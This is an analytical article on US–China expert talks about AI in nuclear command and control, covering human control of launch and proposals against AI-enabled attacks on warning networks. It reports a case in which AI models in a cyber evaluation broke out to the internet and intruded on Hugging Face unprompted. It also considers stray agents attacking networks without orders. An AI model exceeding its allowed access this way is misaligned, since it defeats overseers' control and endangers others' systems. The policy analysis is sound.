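# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and nuclear command and control

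## The start of the dialogue and the question of off-limits targets, 2019–2020

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held closed meetings of American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence and national security. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The meetings are a Track II dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Talks between governments are called Track I.

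The dialogue matters for nuclear weapons because it came to address nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold a nuclear strike. Militaries can use AI within their own NC3 or to attack a rival's, and participants in the dialogue later took up both problems. They agreed that humans must control the decision to launch, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024. From 2025, some participants also proposed limits on AI-enabled attacks against the other side's NC3. In 2019 and 2020, the participants started with the broader question of whether any targets should be off-limits to AI-enabled weapons.

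### Hosts, funders and the first three meetings

Two people who were there at the start of the dialogue described how it began at a webinar in January 2025. In the transcript, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, a former Brookings fellow, recalls that by 2018 AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was improving faster than they had expected. Officials and commentators in Washington and Beijing talked of an arms race, but the two countries had little trust in each other and hardly discussed the subject together. Meserole and his colleagues wanted a channel through which each side could explain its intentions. In Meserole's reading of the history of nuclear non-proliferation, useful norms had developed between two powers before spreading to others, so they thought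 it made sense to begin with the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled more specifically that the dialogue began after a July 2019 session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, a security conference. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and asked for a US–China dialogue. The first meeting followed in October. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the American side. Allen is a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan. The money came from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

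The dialogue was unofficial, but its Chinese side had ties to the state. CISS takes research commissions from China's foreign, science and finance ministries, according to a profile of the centre in its *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026). The Chinese project members in 2020 included an engineer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. CISS (2021) described a project seminar attended by people from two military universities, including Zhu Qichao, who was by then leading the Chinese team. These ties gave ideas from the meetings a fairly direct route to the Chinese government and military, though they don't make a participant's opinion Chinese policy.

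The first three meetings took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, in Munich on 14 February 2020 during the annual security conference, and online on 26–27 October 2020, after the pandemic had stopped travel (CISS, 2020). Before the third meeting, groups of members worked on separate questions and exchanged findings. According to CISS, participants then broadly agreed that humans should supervise autonomous decision-making by AI throughout, and that the two countries should build a mechanism for managing AI-related crises. CISS mentions "restricted zones" for AI-enabled weapons as a topic but does not list any.

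### From sensor to launch order

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) gives the clearest short description of NC3 among the sources. It separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the means of exercising that authority, including people, procedures and equipment. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the dialogue began. He lists five functions from US doctrine. Managing the forces and planning for their use go on all the time, while situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction run in sequence during an attack.

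Monitoring begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missiles. Officers at warning centres judge whether the signals are real and where the missiles are heading. They report to command posts, which connect the president with military advisers. The president decides whether to strike and with which weapons. If the president orders a strike, force direction begins. Command posts send a coded order to the crews of submarines, bombers and missiles, who check the codes before they act. Under launch-on-warning, where a state fires before the incoming missiles land, the whole sequence may have to happen within minutes. In other situations, leaders would have days or weeks.

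A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system must always deliver a genuine order and never allow a launch without one, and these requirements are in tension. An attacker can do harm by blocking a real order or by creating the conditions for a mistaken one. There are also many possible targets. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, Shanahan notes, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. China has to perform the same basic tasks but publishes much less about how it does so.

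### AI inside NC3 and AI against it

People often confuse two uses of AI that need different remedies. In the first, a state puts AI into its own NC3, for instance to sort warning data. The software may make a mistake, or officers under pressure may trust it too readily, a habit known as automation bias. The principle of human control of launch, which concerns a state's own forces, applies to this first use.

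The other use is an AI-enabled attack on NC3, in which one state uses AI to disrupt, deceive or destroy another's systems. Human control of launch gives little protection against this, because a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons can still act on false information supplied by someone else. The two problems are connected, since a state that relies on AI for warning also gives its adversary a new system to corrupt.

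The most discussed form of such an attack is cyber intrusion. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that adversaries want to get into NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce (destroying the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them) in wartime. It also stresses that remote access and covert control are hard to gain. That judgement predates AI agents that find and exploit software flaws by themselves, so it should carry less weight now.

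An attacker could also tamper with the data that train or feed a warning system, so that it misses a real missile or reports one that does not exist. Forgeries would target people instead. Shanahan describes fake audio or video of political and military leaders, and disinformation that language models tailor to distort warning indicators or even internal military communications. Physical attack is another risk, and radars and communications antennas are easier to damage than missile silos. Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS researcher, points to AI that is better at recognising silos and to cheap, hard-to-detect drones that can hit important military sites (Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a paper on the militarisation of AI).

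Losing part of its warning network during a crisis could lead a state to use nuclear weapons. The state may not know whether the cause is a fault, a spy, or the start of an attack meant to disarm it. Finding an intruder would not show which kind of intrusion it was, because spies and saboteurs may get in the same way. If it is an attack, the state could lose its ability to retaliate by waiting, so it has a reason to disperse its weapons, loosen its launch procedures or fire early. The other side may take these steps for preparations to strike. An attack that cut leaders off from their own forces could also leave them unable to order a halt.

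Entanglement, the sharing of satellites, networks or missiles between nuclear and conventional missions, makes the wrong reading more likely because an attack on one mission may look like an attack on the other. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, treat it as a way for a conventional war between nuclear powers to turn nuclear. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear missiles and help to guide missile defences, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, China would have ordinary military reasons to blind those satellites, and the United States would have similar reasons to disrupt the DF-26's command network, but the victim could not be sure that the attack had no nuclear aim. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that cyber warfare makes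 this risk worse. Either side could come to fear for its nuclear deterrent. The South China Morning Post quoted a report according to which Chinese cyber operations meant to protect China's own deterrent might make US officials fear for theirs.

These arguments rest on reasoning about how an attack on NC3 could lead to a nuclear launch. No nuclear power has yet launched a nuclear weapon because of such an attack, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that one would. Declaring NC3 off-limits is difficult because the same features that make it dangerous to attack also make it a valuable military target. A state that expects a nuclear attack would very much want to be able to disrupt the launch order, and promising to leave NC3 alone would mean giving up that option.

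### The essays of December 2020

Both teams kept their discussions confidential for 15 months. On 17 December 2020 the two leaders published a pair of essays in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. In Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Allen set out four areas on which the dialogue had concentrated:

1. Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on their use against specific targets, and whether there should be "AI-free zones" or other geographic restrictions.
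2. Proportionality and human oversight, as ways to avoid unintended military escalation.
3. Off-limits data: what limits to set on the data that train such weapons, and whether states should agree to prevent attacks that corrupt the data.
4. The part that the United States and China should play in building international norms and reducing risk.

The first of these is a question that Allen did not answer. Noema's companion editorial, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, likewise includes off-limits data and targets among the concerns that any future negotiation would have to address.

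Both teams did affirm some more general points. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular with distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that the dialogue should continue. Allen added that these understandings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

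He argued for moving early because serious debates about cybersecurity had begun only after states had built a global network and exploited it. AI weapons in 2020 were mostly immature, and he argued that support for restraint would be harder to find once armed forces had paid for them and included them in their plans.

Fu Ying's essay starts with the campaign for a total ban on weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously. She thought a global consensus on a ban would be hard to reach and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable". She believed governments would do better to hold the weapons to existing international law and work on preventing accidents and escalation. She did want some prohibitions, including one on decision-support systems that take no account of responsibility or risk. She also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons by autonomy in five levels: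 semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Clear levels were meant to make it easier to define the human role at each. She names the levels but does not say where one ends and the next begins, or what a commander may do at each.

Such a scale would miss much of the danger to NC3 because it measures how much a machine does by itself, not what it is used against. If an officer used a modest AI tool to break into an early-warning network and approved every step, the operation would rank near the bottom of the scale but could still set off the sequence that leads to nuclear use.

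The legal principles have a similar gap. On 18 December CISS and Brookings presented the project's "preliminary outcomes" at a forum at Tsinghua, which CISS (2020) summarised. Li Bin, the Chinese team lead, argued for building the basic norms of international law into the design of AI-enabled weapons. Chinese experts suggested a "traffic light" rule that would bar these weapons from attacking civilian targets and restrict them to fully identified military ones. Taken by itself, that rule would permit an attack on an early-warning radar, which is a fully identified military target. The law of armed conflict exists mainly to protect civilians from the direct effects of an attack, whereas the danger in striking NC3 is how the other government may respond. Allen's second area comes closer to addressing this danger because it considers escalation, but he tied it to proportionality and oversight,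 not to any particular target.

Neither leader's essay mentions NC3. Allen mentions nuclear weapons only as Cold War history, to warn against another arms race, and Fu does not mention them. Fu comes closest when she says that another country might contaminate a training dataset, causing a system to produce false reconnaissance that commanders would then act on. Her description could fit a nuclear warning system, though she did not say so. The attack she describes targets AI, and an adversary could carry it out without using any AI of its own.

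### What the interim reports name

Xiao and colleagues write that each side released project reports at successive stages. No full text of a 2020 interim report appears to be public. The nearest substitute is CISS's summary of the December forum. The only targets it describes as off-limits are civilians and civilian facilities. Panellists also warned that misuse of AI could shake "strategic stability", the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, but the summary does not link that warning to a target.

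Later interim accounts do not provide the missing information. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), labelled "Interim Report" and covering nine rounds, does not mention nuclear weapons or name any off-limits target. Its American counterpart from the same spring, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, says that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Its list of things that AI-enabled systems might threaten omits NC3 but includes hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids and air traffic control.

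People close to the dialogue knew of the idea of making NC3 an off-limits target and may well have raised it behind closed doors, although the texts published in 2020 do not show it. Li Bin co-wrote the 2018 study of entanglement. He and Lu Chuanying, who was later a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, both co-wrote *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which came from a separate project on cyber threats to NC3 and appeared four months after the *Noema* essays. Lu told the South China Morning Post that the best solution would be a US–China agreement prohibiting cyberattacks on each other's nuclear systems, but he doubted that the two governments trusted each other enough to reach one, or could verify it if they did.

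The first published sign from within the CISS project came a year later, in December 2021, when Zhu wrote about the dialogue after five rounds. He reported that experienced military and diplomatic participants had shown, to varying degrees, worry about an unintended war between the two countries. In his own discussion of technical failures, he wrote that biased data could lead AI to give commanders bad advice, and that the use of AI-enabled cyberattacks to damage nuclear command and control was even more dangerous. He gave the nuclear risk one sentence and did not present it as something the dialogue had agreed.

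## From human control of launch to the Biden–Xi statement, 2021–2024

Zhu was writing a few weeks after the fifth round, which the two teams held online on 30 October 2021. They worked through five hypothetical cases in which autonomous systems and AI escalated a conflict. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*, both sides concluded that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons with extra caution in high-risk areas, which CISS did not name.

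The experts may well have discussed nuclear weapons early in the dialogue. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the hypothetical cases they worked through. At a Brookings webinar in January 2025, she recalled that her first set included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, but found that people would discuss things in an invented case that they would otherwise have avoided. She wrote the cases so that nobody could tell whether the accident was American or Chinese, and in later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She gave no dates, so it is unclear from her account when the experts first talked about nuclear launch.

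Chris Meserole recalled that in the early rounds the teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. People who wanted to move fast could argue that holding back for safety was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers. Meserole thought the memos had weakened that argument.

Human control of launch became part of the dialogue's published common ground on 5 April 2024, almost seven weeks after the ninth round in Munich. In an article for Brookings, Colin Kahl and Ryan Hass, who led the American team, listed what the two sides agreed on. Most of the list repeated the essays of December 2020, but it added that people, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be accountable for it. Official talks on AI were due to start within weeks, and Kahl and Hass wrote that the experts had worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain the confidence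 to deal with each other directly.

CISS published its own interim report a day later and left out nuclear weapons, so the evidence from that spring that the Chinese experts agreed comes from the Americans. The omission does not necessarily mean they disagreed. Beijing had not yet accepted the principle, and a centre that works for Chinese ministries had good reason not to publish support for it before they did. In January 2025, Kahl repeated the claim that the Chinese experts had agreed, with three members of their team on the panel. Xi had endorsed the principle by then, so they risked nothing by going along with the claim.

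### Two glossaries instead of one

At the seventh round the teams set up a working group on terminology. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides had reached what CISS calls a joint interpretation of 25. Xiao Qian said they took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

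Each team of experts collected the definitions that its own government's agencies used, and the two sides compared them. They did not try to write joint definitions, which Kahl and Hass explained would have meant settling for the lowest common denominator. Comparing existing definitions made sense if the aim was to prevent misunderstanding, because officers in a crisis will use their own military's vocabulary, not one negotiated by scholars. The teams started at Munich with six entries: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and a paired entry on autonomy and automation.

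The American glossary came out on 30 August 2024, and Brookings (2024) warned that none of its definitions was official. The American experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Two of its contributors, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, were at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military.

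The two sides sometimes differed widely, as in their entries on "meaningful human control." In the American definition, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the action is lawful, and engineers have tested the weapon and instructors have trained its operators so that control is effective. The Chinese experts noted that the term was "not an official military term" but an idea from academic papers. As they understood it, a human confirms what the system is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

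Both teams were writing about battlefield weapons, and neither 2024 glossary has an entry for NC3, but the difference would matter for a nuclear launch. Suppose an AI system misreads sensor data and recommends a strike, and a leader with two minutes to decide approves it. The leader's approval before the strike is arguably all that the Chinese entry requires. The American entry also requires that the person know enough to judge, and this leader does not. Two governments could therefore endorse "human control" while meaning quite different amounts of it.

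### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to set up official talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, as Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced. The White House account, republished by the American Presidency Project, said the talks were to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety, but did not connect AI with nuclear weapons. However, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that experts had said before the summit that nuclear command could become a key point of agreement, and China seemed receptive. The idea was therefore public five months before Kahl and Hass published their list.

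According to Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first session of the U.S.–PRC talks. The session took place in Geneva on 14 May. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the delegations. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's list of agencies includes a defence ministry.

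The American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese officials complained about US technology restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement.

At a conference in Washington on 24 June, the moderator asked Chhabra whether nuclear command and control had come up in Geneva (Council on Foreign Relations, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*). Chhabra replied that autonomous systems should not get near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that this was long-stated US policy which allies widely shared. When she asked whether China agreed too, he answered, "Not agreed by China to date." The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear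 forces during the Geneva talks, but Chhabra said only that China had not agreed. The Chinese delegation may have refused, or it may have had no instructions on the subject, in which case Beijing's position had to change less over the next five months.

The presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported their agreement in the same words: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and "stressed" it in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A shorter Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The main difference is that the White House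 readout, unlike the ministry's report, then says the leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). An account from Tsinghua CISS calls the statement a clear red line, while Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says it falls short of a formal agreement. Neither government's text defines human control or provides a way to check it.

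The presidents said nothing about attacks on the other side's NC3. A state could use AI to feed false data into its rival's early-warning system without contradicting the Lima statement, as long as a human decided whether to launch its own weapons. Starting in 2025, some participants in the dialogue proposed ways to fill this gap.

Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that human control leaves much of the danger in place, even for a state's own NC3. Besides automation bias, an error may pass through several systems before anyone sees it. Saltini and Pan propose that the two countries cap the probability of an accidental launch, for instance at one in ten million per year, and borrow the method regulators use to assess nuclear power plants. An analyst starts from a fault, such as an AI system reporting nonexistent missiles, and estimates the chance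 that each safeguard fails to catch it. With invented numbers, if such a report occurs once in ten years and the backup system and the operators each miss one in a thousand, the risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in ten million per year. The analyst then adds up the results for all possible faults.

That multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, or at least that the analyst knows how one failure affects the next. This is a poor assumption for an AI-enabled attack on NC3, because a competent attacker would try to corrupt the backup and mislead the operators at the same time. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risks with confidence. They think trying would still be useful, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

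### Whether the dialogue laid the groundwork

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, makes the strongest claim for the dialogue's influence on policy. In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he credits five years of its discussions with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement, but he gives no evidence for this. The article is mainly about three Cold War crises in which he thinks an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to attack. Kahl was more careful at the January 2025 webinar. He said the experts had found they agreed on human control of launch and were proud that the presidents had since endorsed it. That could be true even if the dialogue had no effect on the governments.

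Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, told the same audience that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is doubtful, because the governments had already been negotiating for months when the glossaries appeared, eleven weeks before Lima.

Sullivan, who was in charge of the American side of that negotiation, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year. The Chinese were generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be seen to differ from Moscow if it agreed with Washington. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable and wants them to continue, but he does not credit them with the Lima statement. He has reasons to stress the work of diplomats, just as Brookings has reasons to stress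 that of its experts, but his timetable is hard to reconcile with a large role for the dialogue's publications. If the negotiation took more than a year, it had begun by mid-November 2023, and the experts did not publish their common understanding until April 2024, so they could have influenced it before then only in private.

On the American side, the principle of human control probably passed from the government to the dialogue. The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, as the AI expert Paul Scharre pointed out in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). France, Britain and the United States stated the same principle that year in a joint document for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Saltini and Pan think the Lima wording echoes it. Kahl's career also supports this view. He was the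 Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the United States made its pledge, and had left by the time he spoke at the dialogue's eighth round in Milan in September 2023, which is described in *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS, 2023).

Beijing's agreement needs explaining, and the dialogue could have contributed to it. Chinese participants had links to ministries and the military, and they could report what they heard without changing jobs. The timing also fits, since the tenth round met in Bali on 16–17 June 2024, between the Geneva talks and the Lima meeting, and devoted a whole session to the official talks. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that participants wanted to provide "intellectual support" for them. As quoted in Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight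 on human-centered AI use* (2025), Xiao Qian later said that if the government was not ready to discuss these questions directly, "the academic people or the think tank people should go ahead".

But Beijing may already have accepted the principle. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said in March 2024 that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group took this as a sign that China agreed with the United States. If they were right, the political drawbacks of agreeing with Washington in public held Beijing back, which fits Sullivan's account. Experts who agreed about launch decisions could do little about Russia. They might have made Beijing less suspicious of an American proposal, but this is a smaller contribution than the one O'Hanlon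 describes.

Jack Shanahan took part in a separate US–China Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024. In an interview before he left, reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (Vincent, 2024), he said he hoped such talks would inform official ones on subjects including AI in nuclear command and control. If unofficial talks did help persuade Beijing, nothing published so far separates the effect of the Brookings dialogue from that of the others. The evidence supports only Kahl's modest account, in which the experts agreed and the presidents later endorsed the same principle. A stronger claim would require knowing what the Chinese participants told their ministries between the Geneva and Lima meetings, and whether anyone there acted on it.

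## Proposals against AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, 2025–2026

The Lima statement left the United States and China free to use AI against each other's NC3. About a year later, in a published exchange between members of the two teams, Colin Kahl proposed that both countries give up that freedom. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, opened the exchange with *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which set out a model of how military AI could cause a crisis. Kahl, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, each replied. CISS posted Xiao's reply (2025) on 18 November 2025, so the exchange dates from around then.

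Kahl's reply lists eight steps the two governments could explore. The last is a mutual pledge, meant to supplement the Lima statement, "not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control, and communications". The pledge gives one answer to the question John Allen left open in December 2020, because it names a target that states should never use AI against. Kahl was stricter here than elsewhere on his list. For routine peacetime encounters between the two militaries, such as air intercepts, he would let AI-enabled platforms use weapons if a person authorised it.

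Sisson addressed the subject again in September 2026 with Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University who has also taken part in the dialogue. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings, gives an American and a Chinese perspective. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarised both for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. This human-authorisation rule restricts who may start such an attack but does not ban it.

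Jiang proposed red lines that would stop AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The red line on nuclear use restates the principle the presidents had affirmed in Lima, so Jiang's addition for NC3 is the red line on autonomous attacks. Baptista and Chen reported on 17 September that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. The proposals are the views of two participants, and the dialogue as a whole has not adopted them.

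### Four cases

The three proposals sound alike, but they would allow and forbid quite different things.

| Case | Kahl's pledge | Sisson's rule | Jiang's red line on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer orders an AI-assisted intrusion to disable part of NC3 | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Depends on how much the AI does by itself |
| An AI agent strays into NC3 without orders | Unclear | Forbidden, if the intrusion counts as an attack | Forbidden, if the intrusion counts as an attack |
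| A state uses AI only to spy on NC3 | Unclear | Probably not forbidden | Probably not forbidden |
| A missile hits an early-warning radar without any use of AI | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

Only Kahl's pledge clearly rules out the intrusion that an officer orders. Its wording would still let the attacking state deny that it had used AI to interfere if a language model found the software flaw months earlier and a person then exploited it by hand. Sisson's rule allows the attack because a person started it. As Reuters summarises it, the rule sets no minimum seniority for that person, so an officer acting against instructions might satisfy it.

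Jiang's red line is harder to apply to this case. The officer might choose the target and approve every step, or might tell an agent to disable the warning network and leave it to work out how. A person gives the order in both versions, but in the second the AI does nearly everything that matters. A shared definition of "meaningful human control" would have to specify which version is acceptable. According to Baptista and Chen, Jiang wanted a shared definition so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. The worry is reasonable, since the American entry for the term in the dialogue's own glossaries requires far more of the human than the Chinese one.

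Sisson's rule best fits the case of a stray agent. An agent attacking a conventional military network might follow a shared connection into NC3 and start disabling things there. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models found internet access during a cyber evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Sisson and Jiang would both forbid the agent's attack on NC3, because no person decided on it. The attacking government could reply that a person did initiate the operation, but against a different network. To rule out that defense, the rule would have to require a separate human decision before any attack enters NC3. It would also have to oblige states to take precautions, since a ban cannot deter an act that nobody chose. Kahl's pledge not to use AI to interfere is less clear about this case, because it reads most naturally as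 a promise about deliberate acts.

Whether these proposals cover spying depends on the meaning of "attack" and "interfere". In military usage, an attack normally disrupts or destroys something, which copying information does not do. If Sisson and Jiang use the word in that sense, their proposal would allow an AI agent to break into NC3 to spy without anyone's permission. Kahl's "interfere" might cover more, because an intruder may have to alter software or silence an alarm to get in. Both governments presumably want to keep collecting intelligence about each other's nuclear forces, so they would insist on the narrower reading. But a defender cannot easily tell spying from sabotage, so a pledge that exempts spying would still allow intrusions that could set off a crisis.

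None of the proposals would forbid the missile strike, although the government that lost the radar would have as much reason to fear a nuclear attack as if AI had disabled it. If the attacker instead used a drone that finds the radar with AI, Kahl's pledge would cover the strike, provided "interfere" includes physical destruction. Jiang's red line would cover it if the drone chose the target by itself. Sisson's rule would not apply, because it concerns cyberattacks.

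Kahl's pledge would also cover more attacks over time if, as he expects, militaries eventually integrate AI into almost all their systems. Almost every attack on NC3 would then use AI in the planning, the targeting or the weapon, so a government that had signed what looked like a narrow promise about AI would have given up nearly every means of attacking NC3. That would be good for stability, but it is also a reason to expect governments to interpret "use AI" narrowly or not to sign.

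In an earlier paper, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) suggested that the two governments explore commitments not to attack the AI systems within each other's NC3, whether by cyberattack or by corrupting their data. This proposal differs in that it depends on the target, whatever tools the attacker uses. The officer's intrusion would break such a commitment if it hit an AI system, even if the officer used no AI. It might not break the commitment if it hit an older part of NC3 that contains no AI.

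### Accidents that look like orders

Sisson's 2025 model helps explain why she concentrated on who starts an attack. It divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis begins with a technical failure or a government act. The model classifies government acts as disruptive or destructive, and as intentional or "accidental/unauthorized". The other state does not see the initiation phase. Sisson points out that states observe both failures and deliberate uses as actions by AI-enabled platforms.

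If both states followed the human-authorisation rule perfectly, no AI agent would attack NC3 by accident, and fewer crises would begin. But the rule might make any accidents that still happened more dangerous. A state that trusted its rival to follow the rule would conclude that an AI-enabled attack on its NC3 had been ordered, even if the rival's precautions had failed. A state that distrusted its rival would have the opposite problem, because a government that had ordered an attack could always claim that its agent had acted without authorisation. A government could make the same excuse under Kahl's pledge.

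Kahl seems to have seen part of this difficulty. He also suggests mutual definitions of accidental and unauthorised disruption, and standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian warned in a June 2026 essay, published in a collection by Xiao and colleagues, that malfunctions may become harder to distinguish from deliberate attacks, and that this ambiguity could be destabilising in a crisis.

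Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar who contributed to the same collection, made a more specific proposal in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Qi proposed a channel deliberately limited to establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading. It would leave the question of blame for later. The two sides would agree in advance to send the time window, the sector affected, how confident they are about who is responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what they have done to contain the problem. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline has a similar purpose.

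Most of that information would be of limited use to a suspicious government, since a state that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The report on containment is probably the most valuable item because the victim can check it. If Beijing tells Washington that it has shut down a stray agent and the intrusion stops, the claim of an accident becomes more believable. It still isn't proof, because a state could pause a deliberate attack after completing the first stage and call it an accident.

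### Whether anyone could check

Before proposing his pledge, Kahl described the main obstacle to it, which he calls AI's "double-distinguishability problem". Past attempts at arms control suggest that states find it especially difficult to cooperate over a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike. Software with military uses, such as offensive cyber tools, is likely to sit in civilian networks as well as military ones. It is also extremely difficult to tell from outside which military drones or satellites contain AI. More openness would help, but it could expose weaknesses or let the other side spy.

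A government accusing its rival of breaking the non-interference pledge would have to find the intrusion into NC3, trace it to the rival and show that AI had played a part. The first two are familiar problems in cybersecurity. The third arises only because the pledge is limited to AI, and a pledge not to interfere with NC3 by any means would avoid it. Sisson's rule would be even harder to check, because the evidence of who gave an order, or that nobody did, lies inside the attacker's own command. An inspector would need access to the units that carry out secret cyber operations, whose tools stop working once the other side knows about them.

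Kahl accepts that verifiable agreements on military AI may be difficult to devise and enforce, and he recommends starting with "no-regrets" measures. The pledge is probably not one, because a state that made it would give up a valuable wartime option. A state would lose much less by promising to tell the other about exercises with drone swarms, which he also proposes.

The human-authorisation rule looks better on this point, though it is harder to verify. Neither government wants its own software to start a nuclear crisis, so each has a reason to follow the rule whether or not the other does. The same was true of the Lima statement. In a war, however, one side might see a large gain in disabling the other's NC3, and it would be tempted to break the pledge as long as it expected to escape detection. But the rule does not address ordered attacks, which are probably the greater danger in such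 a war.

### What belongs to NC3

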